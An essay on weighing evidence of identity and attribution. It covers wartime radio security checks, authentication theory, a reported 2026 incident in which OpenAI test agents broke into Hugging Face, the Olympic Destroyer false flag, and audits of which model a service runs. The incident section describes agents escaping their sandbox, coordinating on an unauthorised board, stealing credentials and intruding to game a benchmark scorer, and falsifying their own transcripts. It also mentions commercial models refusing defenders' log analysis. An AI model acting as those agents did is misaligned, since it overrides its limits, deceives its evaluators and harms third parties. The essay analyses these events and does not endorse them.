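By his own account, Marks also tested his suspicion by sending a Dutch agent a message too garbled for an ordinary agent to decode, and the reply showed that someone had decoded it. In another exchange, a wireless operator signed off with "HH", short for "Heil Hitler", and got "HH" back at once. A German would be much more likely than a free Dutch agent to give either response. In January 1943 Marks reported that the Germans probably held all or nearly all of the agents.

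This evidence rests largely on Marks's memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide*. He wrote it in the 1980s, but according to The History Herald's piece of the same title, the book failed to get official clearance and appeared only in 1998, some 55 years after the events. Marks had an obvious interest in remembering that he had been right, and later retellings of his story don't add independent support. The escaped agents confirmed his conclusion, but that does not show that he reached it as early, or by such neat reasoning, as he remembered.

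### Incompetence or a deliberate sacrifice

Many people found it hard to believe that London could have missed so much. The Spectator's 1953 reviewer thought the story implied either treachery or nearly inconceivable incompetence. A postwar Dutch inquiry had left some suspicion of treachery at SOE headquarters. According to one theory, the British knowingly sacrificed the agents to mislead Germany about where the Allies would invade.

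Supporters of this view can point to the missing checks, the unfamiliar operators, MI6's quick reaction to a similar case, and official secrecy. Hansard's *British Secret Service (Mr. H. M. G. Lauwers)* records a parliamentary question about why the government had refused to let British official witnesses testify to a parliamentary inquiry. The government also told Parliament that publishing details of secret organisations was against the public interest. But a government would probably say this whether it was hiding a plot or an embarrassing failure, so the secrecy is poor evidence for either.

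The theory also has to explain what London gained. According to Time, London delivered tons of explosives and thousands of automatic weapons to the enemy, along with the agents. False messages could have misled the Germans with far smaller losses. London's reminder about security checks is also evidence against the theory, because someone pretending to be fooled would be unlikely to want to draw attention to the missing checks. Supposing that London sent the reminder to seem innocent adds a detail to the theory to fit the evidence against it.

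Incompetence on this scale was also conceivable. The Spectator (2002) compares the affair to Britain's Double Cross system, which controlled the German agents sent to Britain and which the Germans never discovered. The economist van der Mandele notes that other SOE sections also failed to heed signs that the enemy had taken over their radios, and suggests "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a favoured idea, as an explanation. The historian M. R. D. Foot, who wrote SOE's official history of the affair, blamed capable German police work and incompetence in London.

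A third explanation, between simple error and a plot, is that SOE officials demanded more proof that agents had been captured than that their missions were succeeding. The Spectator's 1998 reviewer thinks SOE feared for its survival if it admitted the truth, because much of the regular military distrusted it and MI6 disliked it as a rival. Officials with that fear could have discounted the warnings without knowing that the agents were in German hands. This seems the most plausible account of why repeated warnings led to so little action, but confirming it would require direct evidence of what the officials privately believed.

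### Simmons's model of authentication

The mathematician Gustavus Simmons later worked out how much protection a shared secret can give. *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory* (Simmons, 1985) describes a sender, a receiver and an opponent. The sender and receiver secretly choose a rule for which messages the receiver will accept. The opponent knows all the possible rules but not which one they chose.

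An attacker can use impersonation, sending a message before the real sender has sent anything, or substitution, intercepting a real message and replacing it with a different one.

Suppose every message must carry one of k possible marks, only one of which is valid, and that each is equally likely to be the valid one. A blind impostor chooses the first mark with probability q₁, the second with q₂, and so on. His chance of success is

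q₁ × 1/k + q₂ × 1/k + … + qₖ × 1/k = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) / k = 1/k

If all 20 possible marks are equally likely, someone guessing the mark succeeds 5% of the time however he guesses, because his probabilities of guessing each mark (the q's) add up to 1. If operators tend to favour certain marks, he can do better by choosing the most popular one.

Maurer (2000), in *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing*, treats the receiver's decision as a choice between two hypotheses about who sent the message. If the true sender always includes the valid mark and an impostor guesses at random among k possible marks, a valid mark is k times as probable from the true sender as from the impostor. With 20 possible marks the likelihood ratio is 20, whereas the familiar voice in the mother's voicemail had a ratio of 1.

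Simmons's general bound measures the secret in bits. Let K be the shared key, which is the secret rule, and W the message as transmitted. H(K) is the opponent's uncertainty about the key at the start, and H(K|W) is his average uncertainty after seeing W. The information that the message carries about the key is the difference:

I(K;W) = H(K) − H(K|W)

Lai, El Gamal and Poor (2008), in *Authentication over Noisy Channels*, state the bound on the probability of successful impersonation, P_I, as

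P_I ≥ 2^−I(K;W)

In the simple case, the key has log₂ k bits and one valid message reveals all of them. The bound is then 1/k, which equals the chance of guessing the key correctly. If a message carries no information about the key, the bound is 1, so a blind impostor always succeeds.

The more a message reveals about the key, however, the more it helps an opponent who intercepts it. The corresponding bound for substitution is P_S ≥ 2^−H(K|W). University of Tartu's *Message Authentication* (2009) illustrates the conflict with two small codes. The message is either "no" or "yes", and the sender and receiver share one of four equally likely keys:

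| Key | First code, "no" | First code, "yes" | Second code, either message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a | a |
| 1 | a | b | b |
| 2 | b | a | c |
| 3 | b | b | d |

Under the first code, an impostor who has intercepted nothing has a 1 in 2 chance of forging a valid message. If he intercepts "no" with the mark a, the key must be 0 or 1, so his chance of forging a valid "yes" is still 1 in 2. Under the second code, his initial chance is 1 in 4, but he can work out the key from a single intercepted message, and every later forgery succeeds.

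The best compromise uses half of the key against each danger. Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, adds that if the same key protects n messages, the opponent's best chance of cheating is at least 2^(−H(K)/(n + 1)). For a 10-bit key with 1,024 equally likely values, that chance is at least 1 in 32 for one message and 1 in 2 for nine. Lauwers's check was worse than this suggests, because it was the same in every message. Anyone who had decoded a few of his genuine messages could have noticed that every 16th letter was wrong.

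These figures assume that the opponent receives a perfect copy of each message. Lai and colleagues show that if noise affects the opponent's reception in a suitable way, a code can use the whole key against both attacks at once. Noise was less helpful to SOE because its checks were deliberate mistakes. A bad signal could hide these among accidental errors, though it was unlikely to have corrected the mistake at every 16th letter.

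### A captured sender, a stolen key and an ignored alarm

Simmons assumes that the sender and receiver trust each other completely and that neither helps the opponent. A captured operator who cooperates with his captors breaks that assumption. He knows the valid mark, so he can include it in every message they write. The mark would then be equally likely to appear whether he was free or a prisoner, and a larger k would not change that.

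The security check tried to solve this further problem by letting a prisoner signal his capture secretly. It depended on his being willing to withhold the mark and on his captors being unable to tell that he had. Simmons's bound does not cover either condition. Lauwers withheld the mark, and also described elaborate efforts to warn London in other ways. He reportedly worked the letters "CAU" and "GHT" into his messages.

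Someone who steals a sender's key can defeat authentication without the sender's cooperation. Simmons notes that an opponent who knows the chosen authentication rule can deceive the receiver with certainty. According to the CIA's notes, Schreieder claimed that Van der Reyden had disclosed someone else's code and security check. An imitator with unlimited power, such as one posing as God, would not need anyone to disclose the key.

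Finally, the model assumes that the receiver rejects invalid messages. Suppose he accepts a message with a wrong or missing mark with probability a. A blind impostor's chance of success becomes

1/k + (1 − 1/k) × a

If there are 1,000 possible marks and the receiver excuses nine failures out of ten, an impostor guessing at random has about a 90% chance of being accepted. If the receiver excuses every failure, the chance is 100%. SOE could therefore have lost its agents even with far more complicated checks.

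If SOE had cut off every operator who left out his security check, it could have stranded a free agent who had only forgotten it. SOE could instead have kept talking to such an operator while refusing to drop more agents until it had better evidence that he was free.

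## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a task by taking one action after another without waiting for a person. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Hugging Face learned who had broken in that same month, after another company contacted it about some stolen credentials.

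Nobody doubted that the intrusion had happened, but it took longer to establish who was running the agents, how many there were and what they were trying to do. Each question needed different evidence.

### Signs of an AI agent

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion "end to end". The company had a log of more than 17,000 events across many short-lived computing environments. The software controlling the agents looked like a framework for security research. Hugging Face didn't know which model the agents used and didn't name an operator.

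The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published on 27 July, gave a fuller list of signs. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, the intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed brilliant moves with pointless commands and ran many operations at once. It also took inefficient routes that no human would choose, left encryption keys behind and filled the logs with thousands of lines of invented text. Evron, in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, adds that some comments in the logs read like an agent's reasoning.

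Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A human with well-written scripts can run many operations at once, and careless human criminals also leave keys behind. Pages of plausible but invented output are much harder to explain without a language model. The list was also compiled after the answer was known, since OpenAI had come forward six days earlier, but Hugging Face had reached the same conclusion without that help.

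None of this identified the operator. A criminal gang, an intelligence service and an AI company could all run a capable model inside similar software, and their agents would repeat themselves and invent text in much the same way. An AI agent is much more likely than a human to produce these signs, but one operator's agent is about as likely to produce them as another's.

Evron also mentions benchmark strings throughout the traces. These are more informative about the operator, because most thieves have no reason to run a benchmark, but anyone evaluating a model could have produced them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its own infrastructure, without any involvement from ExploitGym's maintainers.

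On 16 July Hugging Face suggested that the agents might have run on a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or on an unrestricted open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. The agents actually came from a developer testing its own models with their refusals deliberately reduced. Hugging Face didn't claim that its two suggestions covered every possibility, but the case illustrates why an observer should keep some probability for the catch-all, meaning any explanation not on the list.

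### The credentials Hugging Face had already revoked

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with an ExploitGym run. Staff saw no link with Hugging Face at that point. The alert concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own systems, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

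The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody's account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two of them while responding to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports this detail from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. Hugging Face then supplied two more matches, as its investigation had also found the same outside account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

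The revoked credentials were fairly weak evidence by themselves. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where someone else could have found them too. Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution, so it might have revoked a credential that nobody had stolen. However, OpenAI says Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken these two. In its report, OpenAI concludes only that the match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident.

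The shared account was probably more informative than the revoked credentials. Suppose OpenAI's staff began the day thinking the odds were 100 to 1 against a connection. If the revoked credentials were ten times as probable with a connection as without one, the odds fell to 10 to 1 against. If the shared account was 1,000 times as probable with a connection as without one, the odds then became 100 to 1 in favour. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two matches are independent.

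The hostname would have been ambiguous if Hugging Face had found nothing else. Intruders often work through other people's computers, so OpenAI could have been another victim. OpenAI's records removed most of that doubt because they linked the stolen credentials to agents that OpenAI had started.

On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that Hugging Face had still not publicly attributed the attack. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

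OpenAI's admission is strong evidence of who was responsible, because a company has little to gain by falsely confessing that it hacked a business partner. It is weaker evidence about details that make OpenAI look better or worse. The announcement said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". An internal alert did flag the activity on 19 July, but that was three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI connected the two only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

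OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and repaired it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Throughout the attack, it held records that could have identified the intruder, but nobody there was looking for one.

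### Counting actions and counting agents

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, in which it reported recovering about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs that the agent had left in a code sandbox. The actions were dated between 9 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed. The timeline refers to "an autonomous AI agent", in the singular.

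A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a very different account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

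The two counts are compatible because one is of actions and the other is of agents. Over the period of the logs, 17,600 actions average one every 22 seconds, which a single agent could manage. Divided among 700 agents, they average about 25 each. One agent can also start several processes, so many operations running at once could still come from a single agent. To count the agents, an investigator needs to know which actions belong to the same agent. OpenAI's transcripts contained that information because each recorded a single agent's run.

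Both figures are also somewhat imprecise, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover and some of the 700 agents may have taken part only briefly.

Nearly all the agents were copies of one model reading the same message board, so we can't infer the number of independent decisions from the number of agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. A few shared causes may explain nearly all the decisions to attack, whereas we would look for 700 reasons if 700 unconnected people had each decided to attack Hugging Face.

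### Test answers or clues about the scorer

As far as Hugging Face could infer, the agents carried out the whole intrusion to "steal the test solutions" and cheat on their test (company summary, quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had given much the same explanation on 21 July.

Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but they conclude that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the required way. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit using the intended weakness. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. They believed, however, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong route. They hoped that records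 of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to get around this. (OpenAI had not actually included such a check.)

To Hugging Face, the two motives would look almost the same, since either would send agents looking for material about the benchmark. The agents did take solutions, but according to Help Net Security these were three partial datasets for CyberGym, a different benchmark, so the theft doesn't clearly show what they were looking for. The messages and written reasoning are better evidence, because agents that already knew how to produce the answers had little need to steal them. METR's explanation therefore seems stronger, at least for most of the agents.

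OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, still says that agents thought Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that report before it came out. The two accounts emphasise different things, but each could be right about different agents.

Accounts also differ on whether the agents recognised that they were doing anything wrong. In July Forlini wrote that they may not have thought of their actions as cheating. She quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Wijk and colleagues found reasoning in which agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The agents said they joined partly because the research was useful, and they were generally inclined to help their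 "peers". The simulated commands suggest that they were avoiding damage, which is compatible with knowing that they shouldn't have been there. It is harder to tell how far such reasoning reveals what an AI system intends.

### The limits of OpenAI's records

METR's investigation relied on records from OpenAI, which also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and an episode on 26 May, when OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this episode to the July attack, but checking that was not part of METR's task. The period also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

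The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also admit they kept in mind that harsh treatment of OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

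They tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, though the transcripts were missing some actions. This is a useful check on how OpenAI selected the transcripts, but it can't detect agents that never posted on the board.

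Some agents had also falsified their own records, which was a more unusual difficulty. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, but the false records could mislead both. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they don't rule out having missed subtler changes.

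Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes, and the investigators thought they often described the behaviour too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that the agents lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

These problems most affect the account of motive, which depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning and on which passages the analysis software picked out. A few altered transcripts would hardly change the estimate of 700 agents, and would not cast doubt on OpenAI's responsibility, which Hugging Face's evidence also supports.

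OpenAI's account has a similar weakness, since the company decided what to investigate and what to publish. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR did not check OpenAI's report. Hugging Face could confirm what had happened on its own systems, but outsiders still depend largely on OpenAI for information about events inside the company.

### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

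While trying to identify its attacker, Hugging Face wanted commercial AI models to help with the log, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the company from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

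An attacker trying to improve an attack might submit the same commands as a defender. The text of the request then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and adding "I am investigating a break-in" hardly helps, because an attacker can type that too. The decision to answer or refuse can depend only on how common attackers are among people who send such requests and how much harm a wrong decision would do. If helping one attacker is 50 times as harmful as turning away one defender, refusing is the better policy even when 95% of the requests come from defenders. Refusing was still the wrong result for Hugging Face, which was dealing with agents whose safeguards OpenAI had relaxed.

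Wijk and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off the model's cybersecurity filters for them. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access. Both solutions identify the user by something other than the text of the request, as a wartime security check was meant to do. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a model of their own ready before an attack, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

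The investigators had trouble classifying both people and files. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't distinguish scattered benchmark code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Someone had fabricated evidence on purpose in an earlier attack, but Lee thinks the agents fabricated large quantities of it "without meaning to".

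### The false trail in Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, researchers had found features in the malware they associated with groups linked to China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), dated 14 February, warned that this mixture might be a sign of deliberate deception.

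Cisco Talos, another security research group, explained that similar code is poor evidence of authorship because attackers, like other programmers, share and reuse code. Two unrelated groups may have taken code from the same source, or an attacker may include another group's code to mislead analysts. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, compared a file-deleting routine in Olympic Destroyer with one used by Lazarus, a North Korean group, and called the resemblance "no more than a weak link" in its analysis on Securelist.

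Kaspersky then found evidence that looked much stronger. Microsoft's programming tools add a block of data called a Rich header to the programs they build, recording which tools the programmer used. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files was identical to one in earlier Lazarus programs, and SecurityWeek reports that it appeared in no other files in Kaspersky's database. Coincidence was therefore a poor explanation, and Kaspersky tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible.

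The researchers reconsidered, Kaspersky later explained, because they found methods that didn't fit Lazarus at a site in South Korea that the attack had hit, and because the motive seemed wrong too. They went back to the header, checked each feature by hand against the program it belonged to, and found that the features did not match the code. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* credits the researcher Igor Soumenkov with noticing the mismatch. Somebody had therefore copied the header from a Lazarus program. A second version of the wiper, uploaded to a malware-scanning service from France on 9 February, further supported this explanation.

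Analysts were right that the header was rare, but its rarity only made a coincidental match unlikely. Anyone with a copy of a Lazarus program could also copy its header. That possibility limits the likelihood ratio, as a possible conspiracy did for Babbage's witnesses. If an impostor would copy the header half the time, the ratio for Lazarus over the impostor is at most 2, even if the header appears in only one innocent file in a billion. Impostors also have more reason to copy a trace that analysts trust, which lowers the limit further.

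A copied trace can be exposed if it doesn't fit the evidence around it. Suppose analysts initially consider Lazarus three times as likely as an impostor, and the matching header doubles the odds to 6 to 1. If a genuine header would fail to fit its program one time in 1,000 and a copied one would fail half the time, the mismatch is 500 times as probable with an impostor, and the odds become about 83 to 1 against Lazarus. These invented numbers show why the small inconsistency mattered more than the perfect match.

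Lazarus could conceivably have put a badly copied version of its own header in the program so that analysts would think someone was framing it. But that plan would work only if somebody noticed the forgery. If analysts had missed the mismatch, Lazarus would have incriminated itself. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky thought the attackers had counted on the forgery being "very hard to prove", and nobody was known to have used this kind of evidence for attribution before.

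The copied header showed that the attacker wanted people to suspect Lazarus, but it did not identify the attacker. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russian military intelligence in 2020.

Someone could have tried to frame OpenAI in a similar way. Benchmark strings and the name of an OpenAI server are easy to write into a log, so Hugging Face would have been right to hesitate if it had had only those. The stolen credentials would have been harder to plant because OpenAI found them during its own investigation. An impostor would have needed to break into Hugging Face and also make OpenAI's records show that OpenAI's agents had done it. By 19 July, the agents themselves were the only intruders known to have gained that much control over OpenAI's research systems.

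## What an AI system says it is

Hugging Face had to work out from its logs what kind of system had attacked it. Someone using a chatbot can ask it what it is, but the answer may be wrong. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of the 41 AI models tested named a developer other than their own. A model from the French company Mistral, for example, named Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Five models named OpenAI, the most common false answer. In *STEMMA* (2026), another test of models' claims about themselves, those that named the wrong company mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

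### Four explanations for a wrong name

A Mistral model might name Anthropic for several reasons:

- Its training data included text written by Claude. The web contains many conversations with chatbots, and a model trained on them may learn to produce "I am Claude" along with everything else.
- The developer deliberately trained it on Claude's answers, which is a cheap way to copy some of another model's abilities.
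- The operator of the service told it to. Operators can put instructions, called a system prompt, in front of the user's first message, and users normally can't see them.
- The service was running a different model under Mistral's name.

*Just Ask* suggests that text from the best-known companies dominates the data developers use in the later stages of training. That fits the first two explanations but doesn't show which of the four applies to any particular model.

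All four make the wrong name fairly likely, so the name alone hardly helps to choose between them. The first two are especially hard to separate, because the same text teaches a model the same habit whether the developer collected it by accident or on purpose. Other observations are more useful:

| Explanation | Same model on another service | User adds a neutral system prompt | Answers to unrelated questions |
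|---|---|---|---|
| Stray text in training data | Wrong name remains | Wrong name usually remains | Mostly the model's own |
| Deliberate training on another model's answers | Wrong name remains | Wrong name usually remains | May resemble the other model's |
| Operator's instruction | Wrong name disappears | Wrong name may disappear | Mostly the model's own |
| Substituted model | Wrong name disappears | Wrong name usually remains | Match the substitute's |

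Some of the 11 models named different developers depending on how the researchers asked. This is some evidence against substitution in those cases, since a substituted model would more often name the same developer each time.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became confused about its identity when researchers asked it, through an API (the connection other programs use to reach a model), which version of Claude it was. The paper adds that the public websites for such models appear to use system prompts much like those the researchers wrote for their own experiments. If a system prompt names the model, a correct answer may show only that the operator supplied the name.

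Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how easily an operator could change what a model says it is. They told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. Most answers followed the instruction, though a model occasionally answered that Mistral had trained it. Even without a misleading instruction, the models could name only their family and developer, and their answers about technical details such as size were right less than 5% of the time. A provider could therefore sell a large model and deliver a small one from the same family without changing what the model says it is.

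### Comparing a service with a known copy

A model's claim about its name is easier to check than a claim about its inner states, because outsiders can compare its behaviour with that of a known model. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone with enough hardware can run a reference copy. One answer from each is not enough, because models choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers:

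1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of each.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each fragment from the service and ten from the reference copy, with the same settings.
3. Take two continuations of the same fragment and count the positions at which they match.
4. Average these counts over pairs from the copy (A), pairs from the service (B), and pairs with one from each (C). Then calculate D = A + B − 2C. If the two sources behave identically, D should be close to zero.
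5. Mix all the continuations together, divide them at random into two groups, and calculate D again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a D as large as the real one, conclude that the sources differ.

For example, suppose the copy continues one fragment with "the old bank" and "the old bridge", and the service continues it with "a new bank" and "a new bridge". The copy's two continuations match in two positions, and so do the service's. The four mixed pairs match in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The four continuations can be divided into two pairs in three ways, which give D values of 3, 0 and −3. The real division gives the largest value, but this would happen by luck one time in three. With 250 continuations from each source, luck is much easier to rule out.

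In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. On these figures, a positive result is about 15 times as likely when something has changed as when nothing has. When the researchers replaced one model with another, the test always detected the change, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

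They then tested 31 endpoints, meaning particular companies' versions of particular Llama models, in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That doesn't show that Perplexity had substituted another model. Its answers varied less than the copy's, which a different randomness setting could explain. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.)

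### Error rates in later audits

Later work has made the test look less dependable. Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, though Gao's median also covered larger models and watermarks, which may explain part of the difference. AgentProv, a 2026 study, found that the test wrongly rejected 67% of honest models when the operator had added a hidden system prompt. If the test still detects real changes about 77% of the time in those conditions, a positive result is almost no evidence that the provider is dishonest.

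A provider can also cheat on only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that kept false alarms below 7% on real endpoints. When a provider replaced 10% of its answers with another model's, the test, using 200 queries, detected this in 33% to 100% of simulated audits, depending on the model family and the prompts. At the lowest rate, the provider would pass two audits out of three, so a pass would lower the odds of such cheating by only about a third. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to popular models, also warns that passing Gao's test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the answers collected. A provider who recognises an auditor's questions can send just those to the genuine model.

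Other tests try to identify which model is answering, not just detect that it differs from a reference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses requests for random digits and similar sequences, and also estimates the fraction of traffic a provider has diverted. Parikh (2026) asks for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" in *Forty Questions*. Most models answer "lavender", but a model that answers "petrichor" tends to give the same answer when asked again.

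Parikh uses likelihoods to identify which of 94 models produced a set of answers. He first records how often each model gives each answer. For a new set of answers, he multiplies together each model's probabilities of giving them and picks the model with the highest product. He adds 0.1 to every count so that an answer a model has never given gets a low probability instead of zero. If one model gave "petrichor" six times out of eight and another never gave it, a new "petrichor" favours the first by 6.1 / 0.1, or 61 to 1. With 40 answers, the method picked the right model 92.5% of the time. A system prompt lowered its accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

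If the true model isn't among the 94, the method will still name the one whose answers are most similar. It also can't show why two models are similar. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 are each other's closest match, but Parikh notes that this doesn't prove one came from the other.

### A Llama endpoint that called itself Gemma

Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, for a total of $7.20. Of these, 92 matched the claimed model. For one of the other four, the claimed model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the answers matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates.

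When Parikh asked this endpoint what it was, it correctly identified itself as Gemma 4, although the provider had labeled it as a different model. The billing records supported this. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and different models divide text into tokens differently. The charges for this endpoint matched Gemma's token counts on every message. An operator's instruction could have made it use that name, and training on Gemma's answers might have produced both the name and the similar answers, but neither would be likely to change how the system counted tokens.

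The other three mismatches are less clear. One is consistent with the claimed model running with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The other two varied between runs, and Parikh does not explain them. One of those two involved Mistral's own service for a Mistral model, so it would be risky to treat every mismatch as fraud.

His bills also showed that somebody had added text to his question. Asking for the date used 12 tokens with GPT-4o but 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Five other models gave the correct date even though he wasn't billed for any text that contained it. Parikh used OpenRouter throughout, so he can't say whether OpenRouter or the developers added this information. An auditor who sends no system prompt can't assume that the model received none, so the operator's instruction is harder to rule out.

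An endpoint could be among his 92 matches without being identical to the original model, because an altered Llama can still be more like Llama than like any other model. He also compared each endpoint with other providers' versions of the same model, and this second test flagged 22, including 18 that had matched the model they claimed to be.

Cai and colleagues think a stronger solution would be special hardware that can verify which software it is running. This would provide better evidence than text alone, but only if providers agree to install it.

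### Agents and people on Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum that opened in late January 2026, was supposed to admit only AI agents. Within days it attracted worldwide attention for posts about machine consciousness, manifestos against humanity, and a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. An agent acting alone could have written any of these posts, but a person could also have told an agent what to write or posted in its name.

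*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites reports that an unsecured database let people post as any agent and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Some widely shared screenshots showed posts that had never appeared on Moltbook.

Li tried to separate the agents from the people by looking at when they posted. Agents on Moltbook used software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a fixed schedule that Li gives as every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person might intervene at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

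CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps between posts of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.5. Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as influenced by people, and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify.

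However, an agent can wake regularly without posting regularly. Suppose it wakes every four hours and each time posts with probability p, regardless of what it did before. The number of cycles between posts then has an average of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes has a CoV of 0.71, which Li would call ambiguous. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous. This simple model never produces a CoV above 1, so it doesn't explain Li's largest group, but an agent on a laptop that its owner closes every night might easily have a CoV that high.

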